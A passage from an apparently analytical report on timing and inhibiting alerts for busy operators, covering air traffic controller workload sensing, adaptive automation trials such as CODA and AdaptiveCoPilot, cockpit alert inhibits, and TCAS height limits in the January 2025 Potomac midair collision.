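Personal habits can also change what an action means. Suppose one controller measures distances even when nothing is wrong, in 70% of ten-second monitoring periods instead of the usual 20%. A measurement then raises the probability of a conflict only from 30% to 33%, and the expected interruption cost to about 10 rather than 19. A system that used the average controller's figures would wait too long before interrupting this one. Anderson, Hübener and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, see promise in models trained on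 the individual. In a control room, though, each controller would have to supply enough data, and the model would have to detect changes in their habits.

### From the command to the manoeuvre

Tan (2025) looked at a shorter timescale in *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction*. Tan's "command lifecycle" runs from when a controller starts speaking to when the aircraft begins to respond. In one example, an aircraft began to slow down about 22 seconds after the controller told it to.

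The model uses flight data, the last 60 seconds of the aircraft's movement and pictures of the surrounding traffic to estimate how long the command lasts and how long the aircraft then takes to respond. Tan mainly wanted to infer from an aircraft's movements when the controller was speaking, which could show how busy controllers were where no audio is available.

Its estimates of the response delay were off by 8.7 seconds on average, and its estimates of the command's length by 1.1 seconds. The model explained 27% of the variation in the delay and 11% of the variation in length. A much simpler model that used only the structured flight data had slightly smaller average errors for both (8.5 and 1.0 seconds), although it explained less of the variation in the delay. Tan chose the final models using the same data that supplied these results, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

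An error of 8.7 seconds is too large for timing an alert around a readback that lasts only a few seconds. The model might be more useful for estimating when a controller will want to check that an aircraft is complying, which is another poor moment to interrupt.

Tan left out some of the hardest cases: instructions with a condition (such as descending only after a certain point), transmissions with several instructions, and continuous descents, in which an aircraft never levels off and so shows no clear start to a manoeuvre. The software may also match a manoeuvre to the wrong command when a controller gives a new command before the aircraft has finished carrying out the last one. Such overlaps are presumably most common in heavy traffic.

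### Emergencies that fit no known phase

A model can only choose among the phases its designers gave it. Suppose a pilot reports smoke in the cabin, and the controller tells every other aircraft to stay off the frequency. That instruction might have a probability of 0.1% during monitoring and 0.4% during an ordinary conflict. The second is four times the first, so Bayes' rule gives a 63% chance of an ordinary conflict, the same as for the distance measurement, even though the instruction is very rare in both phases.

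One remedy is to add an "unknown" phase with a starting probability of 1%, reducing the other two slightly to make room, and to assume that any particular action has a 10% chance of occurring in it. After the distance measurement, the probability of the unknown phase is still below 1%, because the ordinary phases explain the measurement well. After the call for silence, it rises to about 35%. But the 10% is a guess, and it determines how readily the system concludes that something unusual is happening. If it is too high, the system will mistake every new procedure or unusual habit for an emergency.

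More training data would be of limited help. Half of CODA's 28 types of task never appeared in its 319 hours of recordings, even though these were types of ordinary work. Serious emergencies are much rarer and differ from one another.

An unrecognised phase also makes it hard to know how much an alert would disrupt the operator. The controller dealing with smoke may badly need to hear about a second conflict but should not have to read a notice about a software update. When the probability of an unknown phase is high, it is probably safest to time alerts by urgency alone. Warnings and cautions would then come immediately, and advisories could wait.

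## Estimating the operator's workload and attention

The task a controller is doing, such as checking a readback, only partly predicts how much an alert would disrupt them. Their workload also depends on how much traffic there is, and the same check may be harder at the end of a night shift than at the start. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure the operator's state directly, with sensors that monitor the eyes, heart or brain.

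In experiments, these sensors can often distinguish easy work from hard work. But the systems that act on the readings have each been tested with only a handful of people, and the results are mixed.

### What each signal measures

Asking operators to rate their own workload interrupts them, and *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning* notes that the ratings can be biased. Software can instead estimate workload from signals it reads while they work.

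| Signal | What it can indicate | How quickly it responds | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the operator is looking | Fractions of a second | People can look at something without taking it in |
| Pupil size | Mental effort | About a second | Changes in light |
| Heart rate and its variability | Effort, stress or fatigue | Seconds for the rate, often a minute or more for variability | Movement, emotion, caffeine |
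| Electrical brain activity (EEG) | Effort or alertness | Fractions of a second, though software averages over longer | Blinks and muscle activity |
| Oxygen in the brain's blood supply (fNIRS) | Effort | Several seconds | Breathing, heartbeat, head movement |
| Speech | Stress or effort | Only when the operator speaks | Background noise, personal habits |
| Task performance | Whether the operator is coping | Only once performance changes | Skill, difficulty of the task |

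Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the forehead and measures how much of it the blood absorbs, which depends on how much oxygen the blood carries.

Gaze can help show what the operator is neglecting, as well as what they are doing. An eye tracker on Flight 401 might have detected that neither pilot was looking at the altimeter, while heart or brain sensors would at best have detected that they were busy. But most work on predicting workload from eye tracking has involved pilots, drone operators or laboratory tasks, so there is less evidence for air traffic controllers.

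The physiological signals are hard to interpret because many things affect them. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further complication with brain activity. Activity in the front of the brain rises as a task gets harder, but falls once the task exceeds the person's capacity. A system with a single threshold could therefore confuse an overwhelmed operator with one who is coping well, because both could give the same reading.

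### Holding back messages from a busy platoon leader

*Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of deferral based on measured workload. The system tested, Honeywell's Communications Scheduler, managed radio messages for soldiers on foot and used EEG and heart signals to classify the wearer's workload as high or low.

When workload was high, low-priority messages went to a handheld computer as text, which the wearer could read at any time. High-priority messages still came by radio, announced by a louder tone. The system kept diverting messages until workload had fallen and the wearer had pressed a button to confirm reading the backlog. This stopped it from switching back and forth, but the system had no time limit after which it would draw attention to an unread message.

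Eight men with no military experience played a platoon leader while walking around a field. They kept count of the civilians and soldiers reported by radio, told squads when to move, and solved arithmetic problems that interrupted them twice a minute. They received 3.8 messages a minute in the easy trials. The hard trials raised this to 8.7, including low-priority information about the mission. Each man did both kinds of trial with and without the scheduler.

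In the hard trials, the scheduler significantly improved both the counting and the control of the squads. Participants also responded to the arithmetic alerts in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the easy trials, the scheduler had little effect.

After each hard trial, participants answered three questions about the low-priority messages. They got 30% right without the scheduler and none right with it, because they had ignored the texts.

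Because of recording problems, this last result came from only five people. Dorneich and colleagues report a p value of 0.04, but an exact version of their test can't produce a two-sided value below 0.06 with so few. Still, a score of zero is hard to dismiss. Platoon leaders listen to messages about other units partly to avoid firing on them, so information that is "low priority" when it arrives may become vital a few minutes later. The loss may be avoidable, because in an earlier experiment by the same group, scheduling messages by EEG doubled both message comprehension and situation awareness.

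The experiment also leaves open whether the brain sensors were necessary. The researchers did not compare their system with a scheduler that diverted low-priority messages always, or only when more than a certain number of messages arrived per minute. Since they had designed the hard trials to overload people, a simple rule might have worked just as well.

Sensor errors would matter more in ordinary work, where overload is rarer. In earlier tests, Honeywell's classifier was right 70% to 95% of the time for people on the move. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and an operator is overloaded for six minutes in an hour. It would miss about one of those six minutes and wrongly report overload for about eleven of the other 54. If the system held messages back whenever the classifier reported overload, the operator could have taken them during more than two thirds of that time.

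### Changing the form of cockpit guidance

AdaptiveCoPilot changes how guidance looks and sounds instead of holding it back. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, pilots wore a virtual reality headset and worked through nine preflight procedures in a simulated Black Hawk helicopter. Software used fNIRS readings to classify the load on each pilot's working memory, attention and perception as too low, optimal or too high.

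Microsoft's Phi-3 language model chose how to present the next step based on the pilot's workload. Overloaded pilots mainly saw a ghostly hand pointing to the correct control, while underloaded pilots got more detail, with text or speech added.

Five of the eight pilots were recreational, two had fighter or instructor backgrounds, and one was a Black Hawk pilot. Each used the adaptive guidance, guidance in a randomly chosen form, and a checklist whose only guidance was help in correcting errors.

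| Measure | Adaptive guidance compared with checklist | Adaptive guidance compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time with optimal load on working memory | More | More |
| Time with optimal load on attention | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time with optimal load on perception | More | Less |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

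According to the paper's abstract, adaptive guidance reduced completion times, but the results don't support this. The increase in errors is more worrying. Wen and colleagues suspect pilots became complacent when the system told them what to do. The language model also tended to confuse problems of attention with problems of perception, so it had trouble choosing suitable guidance for either.

The improvement in working memory is weak evidence of a benefit, because the classifier that measured it also controlled the guidance. If the classifier was inaccurate, its readings could have improved without any real improvement in working memory. Errors are a more independent measure, and pilots made fewer of them with the plain checklist.

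Wen and colleagues interviewed 13 pilots, including five who had not taken part in the main experiment, but did not compare the performance of novices and experts. Two Black Hawk experts said that experienced crews wouldn't need the system for routine work, though it could help trainees find the controls. One wanted only mission-critical information during stressful phases such as combat manoeuvres or landings. Another pilot thought that a complete beginner might benefit from the fuller background in the random version. If they are right, pilots with the same workload reading need different guidance depending on their experience.

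Both kinds of guidance appeared if the pilot had not started the next action within ten seconds of the last correct one. This delay was the same however busy the pilot was, so the experiment didn't test when to interrupt.

### Taking work away from the controller

An overloaded controller might be able to attend to an urgent alert if they could hand off their routine work. CODA, the European project that struggled to predict controllers' tasks precisely, took this approach with a system that uses current and predicted traffic, tasks and mental state to decide which flights an AI assistant should handle. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (2026) describes how the project predicts controllers' workload, fatigue, stress and attention using a model of how they perceive, understand and decide.

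*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports the final trial, in which four controllers used the system in a realistic simulation in Madrid in March 2025. Traffic rose steadily, fell or came in two sudden peaks. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each transfer of a flight to the AI. At the higher level, the system transferred flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

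Predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. Live EEG measurement was more reliable than prediction. The controllers were less stressed and fatigued and had better situation awareness, and fewer conflicts occurred during peak traffic.

However, the system did not significantly change the controllers' mental workload, one of the main things it was meant to manage. Bonelli attributes this to controllers still learning to use the system and having to monitor the aircraft that the AI was handling. CODA's website nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. With only four participants, both the benefits and the lack of change in workload are at most a first indication.

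The CODA project reached level 2 of 9 on the technology readiness scale. Level 2 means a concept has been formulated and level 9 means a system has been proven in operation, so CODA is still far from use in a control room.

### The rules controllers wanted

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes how controllers helped to shape CODA's rules. Eight instructors, each with more than 15 years' experience, took part in three workshops, although only two of them attended each of the last two workshops. The resulting design has three modes.

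- Manual: the assistant monitors and informs, and the controller decides who does each task.
- Proactive-Light: the assistant offers to take over a task and waits for approval.
- Proactive-Strong: the assistant takes over a task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

The assistant may take over only routine tasks, and none involving a flight in a suspected conflict. Whether an instruction is suitable for the assistant depends on its purpose as well as its type. A speed change may be suitable if it is meant to smooth the flow of traffic, but not if it is meant to keep two aircraft apart.

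To choose a mode, the software rates traffic, tasks and the controller's need for support as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), both now and in the near future. For each of the three, it calculates

score = (weight for now × current rating) + (weight for later × predicted rating)

where the two weights add up to one. With equal weights, traffic that is low now but likely to be high soon scores 2. The highest of the three scores determines how much support the system gives, so a sensor that wrongly rates the controller as relaxed can't cancel out heavy traffic.

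The system must have a reliable reading of mental state to enter Proactive-Strong, which is sensible. But one of the published rules also sends the system from Proactive-Light back to Manual if the reading becomes unreliable. If an electrode slipped during a traffic peak, the controller would lose help with routine tasks when they needed it most. Elsewhere, Veyrié and colleagues allow the system to stay in Proactive-Light without a reading, which seems safer.

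The controllers rejected the original five-second veto period as far too short. They considered ten seconds better and 15 better still, and wanted to be able to take back a task any time before the assistant started it. They also wanted several minutes' notice of a mode change, because they plan about five minutes ahead.

A longer veto period gives controllers more control, but they still have to notice each transfer. In Proactive-Strong, the system would send transfer notices mainly when the controller was busiest. Veyrié and colleagues mention that a controller might refuse a transfer while waiting for a readback. The notice could interrupt that readback, so a system meant to reduce workload also has to manage the interruptions it causes.

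### Personal baselines and slow readings

A reading that means overload in one person may be normal in another. Honeywell therefore recorded each participant doing easy and hard tasks before the trials. In an EEG study of 37 expert and student controllers, Di Flumeri (2021) recorded a minute with eyes open, a minute with eyes closed and three minutes of an automatic traffic scenario as baselines. Spending a few minutes on a baseline is practical at the start of a shift, but the baseline may no longer fit after several hours of work.

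Calibration also requires examples of real overload, which are hard to create safely. In one of Honeywell's early simulations, participants' other tasks suffered only when at least 30 characters were shooting at them. In a later field test, where real soldiers fired soap bullets at each other, performance often suffered with fewer than three simultaneous tasks. Calibration in a simulator might therefore include no examples of real overload.

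Delay is a more basic problem for timing alerts. AdaptiveCoPilot's software processes fNIRS readings in ten-second windows and filters out fluctuations that repeat faster than about once every eight seconds. If a controller's workload suddenly jumps, the blood takes several seconds to respond, and a ten-second average then takes another five seconds to rise halfway. The average falls just as slowly when the work becomes easier.

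These measurements are therefore better for tracking fatigue or a gradual rise in workload than for finding the end of a readback, which the system can detect faster and more directly from the radio channel.

### Too little work

A controller with almost nothing to do can also miss a conflict, particularly in highly automated systems, where people mostly watch. The MINIMA Consortium's *Evaluation Results* (2018) describes an attempt to prevent this in a simulation of automated arrivals. When EEG and other readings indicated that the controller's attention was fading, the system gave them tasks.

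An operator with a low workload may still miss an alert. A controller who is bored or drowsy may need a more noticeable alert than one who is moderately busy. A system that measured only effort would treat low workload as an ideal time for a subtle colour change, even though the controller might not be looking.

### Who sees the readings

Sensors that detect overload can also reveal that someone is tired, stressed or perhaps unwell. The controllers in the CODA workshops wanted to see only essential warnings, such as "FATIGUE", with details available on request. They also suggested alerting the supervisor when a controller was overloaded or fatigued.

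A supervisor may need this information to relieve someone who is struggling, but giving supervisors access changes what the reading is for. Veyrié and colleagues say CODA's estimate is not a judgement of whether someone is fit for duty, but controllers will find it hard to see it as anything else if a supervisor can use it to take them off a position. Employers would have to agree limits on who can see the data, how long they can keep it and whether it can affect a person's career. Without such limits, controllers would have good reason to refuse the sensors.

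Controllers may also be unable to challenge a reading. According to *From Raw Data to Practical Application*, companies that supply EEG measures often keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't find out exactly how they calculated a score.

### Going quiet at the wrong moment

Overload makes an alert more disruptive, but it also makes the operator less likely to notice the problem without one. In the earlier example, an alert had an interruption cost of 30 units and a benefit of 36 if the controller would otherwise have taken 20 seconds to notice the second conflict. If overload doubles both the interruption cost and the time to notice, the cost rises to 60 and the benefit to 72, so the alert is still worth giving. A system that updated only the interruption cost would compare 60 with 36 and withhold the alert.

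The NINA project, also part of SESAR, tried making relevant alerts more prominent when a controller's workload peaked. According to the NINA Consortium's *Final Project Report*, one version of its display drew attention to them with a moving yellow rectangle. Honeywell's scheduler likewise made the tone for important messages louder. Both designs suggest that when measured workload is high, it is better to remove the information that can wait and make urgent alerts harder to miss than to defer everything.

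Deferring messages depends on assigning the right priorities. In Honeywell's experiment, the researchers decided in advance which messages mattered. In real operations, a routine report of a friendly unit's position could become urgent when another unit prepares to fire in that direction. The scheduler had no way to raise the priority of a text it had already diverted, and the participants' scores suggest that nobody would have read it. A system that defers messages needs to keep checking whether they have become urgent and present them again while there is still time to act.

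## Aircraft alerts that are switched off in set phases of flight

Airliner designers decide in advance in which phases of flight pilots must not be distracted, and inhibit most alerts during those phases. The aircraft doesn't measure how busy the pilots are. The case for inhibiting alerts is very strong during takeoff but weaker on the final approach, where collision-avoidance instructions are inhibited below a set height. That limit played a part in the deaths of 67 people in January 2025.

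### Takeoff and landing

Every airliner takeoff has a decision speed, called V1. A crew that wants to stop must start braking before the aircraft passes V1, or it may not stop on the runway. Stopping gets harder as the aircraft accelerates, because its kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. At 140 knots it has about three times the energy it had at 80, and less runway left to stop on. Braking late can also burst tyres or set the brakes on fire.

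Most faults that trigger a caution are much less dangerous than that. An aircraft that loses one of its generators at 130 knots can take off, climb and deal with the problem in the air. An alert that startles a pilot into braking does more harm than the fault.

During takeoff, the Airbus A320's software blocks most cautions from 80 knots until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet or two minutes have passed since liftoff, whichever comes first. On landing, it blocks them from 800 feet until the aircraft slows to 80 knots. Crews still get the most serious alerts, such as an engine fire. Below 80 knots, they also get minor alerts because stopping is still easy.

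If the fault is still there when the takeoff inhibit ends, the alert appears then. The inhibit works much like bounded deferral, with a maximum wait of a few minutes. This limit makes it fairly safe even when the designers have misjudged how much a fault matters.

The sterile cockpit rule applies the same idea to people. Since 1981, US airline crews have had to avoid non-essential tasks and conversation during taxi, takeoff and landing, and in all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. For example, cabin crew may not call the pilots about a missing catering cart, but they may call about smoke. Crew members judge whether a matter affects safety, so they can make exceptions for cases nobody foresaw when the rule was written, while a software inhibit allows only the exceptions its designers programmed.

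### What designers have to show

The FAA's guidance on flight-deck alerts gives three conditions in which designers should use an inhibit:

- The alert could cause a hazard by distracting the crew or because they respond to it.
- The alert would give the crew information they don't need.
- Several alerts have one cause, and a single higher-level alert can replace them.

The takeoff inhibit meets the first condition. An engine failure that also stops a generator and a hydraulic pump meets the third, because the crew need to hear about the engine first.

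Pilots can also inhibit some alerts themselves. The FAA wants them to have this option when they are about to do something that the software doesn't recognise and that would set off an alert. Its example is a landing with an unusual flap setting, which would trigger an alert that the aircraft is not set up to land. While an alert is inhibited, the display must give a "clear and unmistakable indication" that the crew switched it off.

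The most demanding recommendation in the FAA's guidance is that manufacturers document analyses and tests showing that any delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay or inhibit an alert. The FAA accepts a combination of analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests. It asks for trials of alerts both singly and together, with pilots of varied backgrounds, and lists takeoff and landing inhibits among the things to evaluate.

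The guidance doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It also covers design approval, so manufacturers do this work before an aircraft enters service or when someone modifies it. An inhibit that was justified at approval can later become unjustified even if nobody has changed the aircraft.

### Terrain warnings that pilots switch off

Terrain warning systems show what can go wrong with manual inhibits. They compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground. They produce nuisance alerts when the map is out of date or when a pilot flies low on purpose, so many systems have a switch to silence the alerts.

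In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. The first terrain warning had sounded 38 seconds earlier. The captain assumed the warning system's map was wrong and switched the system off. Investigators found that the crew could have cleared the mountain by climbing within 24 seconds of the first warning.

A sightseeing floatplane hit a mountainside near Ketchikan, Alaska, in June 2015, killing nine people. Its terrain alerts were also switched off. The system was designed for at least 700 feet of clearance in cruise, but local tour pilots could legally fly at 500 feet, so a pilot who left the alerts on would have heard them on many normal flights.

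A clear indication that the alert is off helps a pilot who has forgotten about the switch. It would not have helped the Superjet captain, who had switched the system off less than a minute before and believed that was right. In Alaska, the underlying problem was an alert threshold that didn't suit the flying. A better threshold would probably have helped more than a better switch, because pilots would have had no reason to turn the alert off.

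### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet from Wichita was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River to test its pilot's skills with night-vision goggles. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter.

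According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the tower controller had asked the airliner's crew to switch runways to make room for departures. The approach to the new runway crossed a published helicopter route. A helicopter over the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach path. The Black Hawk was above the 200-foot limit, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

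Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The crew replied that they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller approved. The airliner was then more than six nautical miles away and was one of five aircraft whose lights were visible in the dark. The crew had probably not identified the right one.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
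|---|---|
| 30 | The airliner descends through 500 feet |
| 26 | A conflict alert begins in the control tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 19 | The airliner's crew hear "Traffic, traffic" at 448 feet |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a radio transmission from the helicopter blocks most of the message |
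| 15 | The helicopter crew say they have an aircraft in sight and again ask to keep clear visually |
| 1 | The airliner's nose pitches up sharply |

The airliner carried TCAS, which can give pilots two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory announces that another aircraft is dangerously close and helps the crew look for it. A resolution advisory instructs the crew to climb, descend or level off. The FAA expects crews to take notice of both immediately, although the word "advisory" can suggest an alert that can wait.

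TCAS does not give resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent or below 1,100 feet in a climb. The airliner was descending and at half the 900-foot limit when the danger developed, so its crew got only the traffic advisory. TCAS also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud below 400 feet in a descent, and the airliner would have reached that height about six seconds later at its rate of descent.

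The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and failures in the tower and the helicopter. It did not treat the inhibit as the main cause, but it listed the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor.

### What the crew could do with "Traffic, traffic"

The airline trained its pilots to look for the other aircraft after a traffic advisory, but not to manoeuvre on the advisory alone. The crew had very little time to look. The captain was hand-flying the turn onto final approach in gusty wind. The first officer had to check the aircraft's path and speed, reset a speed marker and watch another airliner taking off from a crossing runway. The spoken alert, "Traffic, traffic", also gives no direction, so a pilot has to find the other aircraft's symbol on a cockpit display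 before searching outside.

A search for the helicopter would probably have failed anyway. For nine seconds after the advisory, its lights were hidden among those of the city behind it. The helicopter also barely moved across the windscreen, as is usual for an aircraft on a collision course.

The NTSB asked two of the airline's crews to fly the same approach in a simulator and rate their workload from 1 to 10. In one run, they received a traffic advisory at about the same point as the accident crew and were told to look for the other aircraft for five seconds. One captain's rating rose from 5 to 7, which is "intolerable" on the scale, and the other's rose from 4.5 to 5. The first captain found that the aircraft had drifted above the correct path during the search, and abandoned the landing.

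The trial used two crews who knew about the accident, so it can't show how a typical crew would react. But it does show why designers want fewer alerts at this height, since five seconds of searching was enough to spoil an approach. One first officer was halfway through resetting the speed marker when the advisory sounded, and kept a hand on the control as a reminder to finish. The memory-for-goals model predicts that this kind of cue will help.

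The height rule allowed the traffic advisory but blocked the resolution advisory, which would have been more useful. The traffic advisory took some of the crew's scarce attention and gave them little they could act on. A resolution advisory would have been more disruptive, because the crew would have had to abandon the landing, but they would not have needed to find the helicopter first.

The rule may also have misled the crew about how serious the danger was. A pilot who hears a traffic advisory and then no instruction could reasonably conclude that the two aircraft will miss each other. That conclusion is sound at 5,000 feet but not at 450, where the system gives no instructions. The display shows "TA ONLY" when instructions are unavailable, but when investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the height limits, only one knew the height below which instructions stop.

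### How the controller responded

The controller's alert was not inhibited, and it began early enough to be useful. The controller was working two positions at once, handling both helicopters and airliners. When the alert sounded, the controller was talking to another helicopter's crew. The controller finished that exchange first, then questioned the Black Hawk crew about six seconds after the alert began.

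The NTSB concluded that the controller should instead have issued a safety alert to both crews, giving each the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or climb. It suggests that the controller asked a question because that takes less thought. A safety alert requires the controller to work out a direction, a distance and a manoeuvre, which is hard for a busy person with a few seconds left. The tower gave the airliner's crew no warning. If they were listening to the controller's side of the conversation with the helicopter, it may have reassured them that the helicopter's crew could see them.

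The alert did little to help. Three methods can trigger it, some by predicting where the aircraft are going and others by measuring how close they are now, but all three produce the same sound and flashing letters, so the controller has to work out how serious each alert is. Conflict alerts were also common in this tower, audible in 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. The NTSB cites an estimate that more than 80% of such alerts are nuisance alerts.

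Designers blocked a whole category of cockpit alerts below a fixed height to protect the pilots from nuisance alerts, and the pilots missed an instruction they needed. The tower controller had less protection from nuisance alerts, and the one alert that mattered sounded like all the others. The NTSB recommends making conflict alerts differ according to the severity of the conflict. That seems better than blocking more of them, although it depends on software that can rank conflicts correctly.

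### Why the limit was 900 feet

TCAS blocks all resolution advisories near the ground, which prevents a type of nuisance alert found during its development. Aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger advisories in aircraft coming in to land. A crew that followed one would have abandoned a good approach to avoid a stationary aircraft.

Newer transponders, the devices that answer radar and TCAS signals, can also report whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air. That made it possible to filter out many of these alerts without a height limit. But according to the NTSB, "the inhibit altitudes were never adjusted".

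A rough calculation shows why the altitude limits on TCAS instructions should at least have been reconsidered. Suppose that, without the limit, TCAS would give 1,000 instructions below 900 feet, only one of them needed. Blocking them all is justified only if the 999 needless instructions would do more harm than the needed one would do good. Now suppose that filtering out aircraft on the ground removes 900 of the needless ones. Blocking the rest is justified only if the remaining 99 would do more harm than the needed one would do good. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, each improvement in filtering weakens the case for a blanket inhibit.

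TCAS still gives needless instructions when pilots are keeping clear of each other visually, because its logic doesn't allow for aircraft that pass close together on purpose. Filtering out aircraft on the ground doesn't prevent these alerts. They happen most around busy airports, and the helicopter route beside this one was a prime example.

The takeoff inhibit can delay a generator caution until the aircraft is safely in the air, but a collision instruction blocked during the final descent is worthless a few seconds later. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute spends about 77 seconds below 900 feet before it lands. Although the two inhibits look alike in a manual, a mistake in the collision inhibit is far more serious.

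### Simulations with lower limits

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory replayed the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment and limits. They ran each version at least 100 times, varying the errors in the position data, and counted near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near-collision |
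|---|---|
| TCAS on the airliner, with instructions down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the airliner, with instructions down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the airliner's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for airliners, and ACAS Xr is a version for helicopters that is still in development. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did, but it would not have given an instruction, because its present height limits are the same as those of TCAS.

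These reductions are large, but they apply to one encounter. The simulated pilots followed every instruction after exactly five seconds, and a crew in a low turn at night might be slower. The report's summary calls the 90% figure a reduction in collision risk, but the simulation counted near-collisions. Most importantly, the replay could not measure the harm from the needless instructions that a lower limit would cause on thousands of other approaches.

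The limit would also have to be much lower. Cutting it from 900 feet to 500 would have made no difference here, because the airliner was already below 500 feet when TCAS first gave an alert. A 300-foot limit only just covers this accident, since the airliner was still at 313 feet about a second before impact. Pilots at that height have little room for a mistake, and a sudden climb could take them towards other traffic.

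Height limits suit helicopters even less well. The draft design for ACAS Xr stops giving alerts below 200 feet, which was the maximum height on that stretch of the route, so it would not have protected a pilot who obeyed the chart. The laboratory expects much more benefit if alerts continue down to 100 feet. The Army crew also carried tablets with a traffic app that could have given an alert 48 seconds before the collision. The app speaks its alerts only above 250 feet, and the helicopter was 9 feet above that at the time. The height made no difference, because the crew's helmets couldn't receive sound from the tablets.

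### What the FAA and Congress have done

On 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA a letter asking it to evaluate lower limits in ACAS Xa for both traffic advisories and instructions. If lower limits prove safe, the NTSB wants the FAA to require them on every aircraft that must currently carry TCAS. Although the simulations suggested a substantial benefit, the NTSB did not ask for a lower limit in TCAS itself, possibly because the FAA stopped certifying new TCAS systems in 2022.

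That choice means a long wait. Engineers completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but European regulators accepted it only in March 2025, and no airline was using it when the NTSB finished its investigation. The NTSB therefore also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft.

The NTSB requested a reply within 90 days. The FAA does not appear to have published a decision on the height limits, but it removed the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route from its charts six weeks after the collision.

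Congress has concentrated on a different technology, ADS-B In, which can show and announce nearby traffic. It uses the position broadcasts that most aircraft in busy US airspace already send through a system called ADS-B Out. Far fewer aircraft have ADS-B In. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not extend the ADS-B requirements. An FAA official later supported extending them at the NTSB's hearing on the accident.

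House and Senate negotiators agreed on ADS-B In requirements in November 2026 but had not yet settled the military provisions, Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. On 7 December, congressional leaders announced a full agreement on the bill, the ROTOR Act. It would require collision-alerting equipment based on ADS-B In by 2031, according to Blair (2026) in *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash*. The requirement would cover military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on high-security missions, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The bill still needs a vote.

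In the NTSB's simulation, ADS-B In would have given the airliner's crew a spoken alert, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", 59 seconds before the collision and a second alert 24 seconds later. Both would have come before the busiest part of the final turn and told the crew where to look. When interruption cost is high, giving an alert earlier is often better than withholding it. But ADS-B In does not tell pilots how to avoid a collision, and requiring it would not change the 900-foot limit.

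### Fixed rules and learned ones

A fixed inhibit has advantages over software that learns when to suppress alerts. It is easy to test, and it lets investigators establish exactly why an alert didn't sound. Pilots can also learn the rule, although the answers from the airline's five pilots suggest that many don't.

Such a rule ignores everything it doesn't measure. The 900-foot limit, for example, switches off alerts about a helicopter on a collision course as well as those about a parked airliner. A learned system could take account of how fast the two aircraft are approaching each other, whether both are flying and what the crew are doing.

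A system that learned from past flights when to issue instructions might still have failed over the Potomac. Helicopters and airliners had passed close to each other there for years without colliding, so the records would have contained many cases in which an instruction was unnecessary and hardly any in which it saved lives. Unless its designers assigned an enormous penalty to a collision, the system could easily have learned to withhold instructions there.

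ACAS X shows that the two approaches can also be combined badly. Below the height limit, a simple rule overrides its carefully tuned costs.

A more promising option is to keep the rule fixed but have it use more information. For example, the software could block instructions below 900 feet only when the other aircraft reports that it is on the ground, and use a much lower limit when the other aircraft is in flight. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to test, so three conditions give 8 and ten give 1,024. Engineers can still check all 1,024, but they can't check every combination of inputs to a neural network that has a hundred of them.

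Somebody also has to notice when the reason for an inhibit no longer applies. The FAA already asks manufacturers to document why they rank alerts as they do. Manufacturers could also document the reason for each inhibit and the change in technology or traffic that would require a new evaluation. For the TCAS limit, that change would have been a transponder that reports whether an aircraft is on the ground.

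## Naval combat, missile control and drone supervision

Airliner designers can inhibit alerts during takeoff because every takeoff goes through the same stages. Naval battles have no fixed order, and a warship's operators are often busiest when they most need to hear about something new. For its Aegis ships, the US Navy adopted a system that lets operators choose which alert to deal with first, instead of having software hold alerts back. Operators liked it, but there is little evidence that it improved their understanding of the battle.

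### Keeping up with the queue

In a 1996 exercise, part of a yearly war game on preventing friendly fire, Aegis identification supervisors received an alert every 11.5 seconds, a rate of about 313 an hour. Each supervisor was responsible for identifying hundreds of aircraft and ships on radar.

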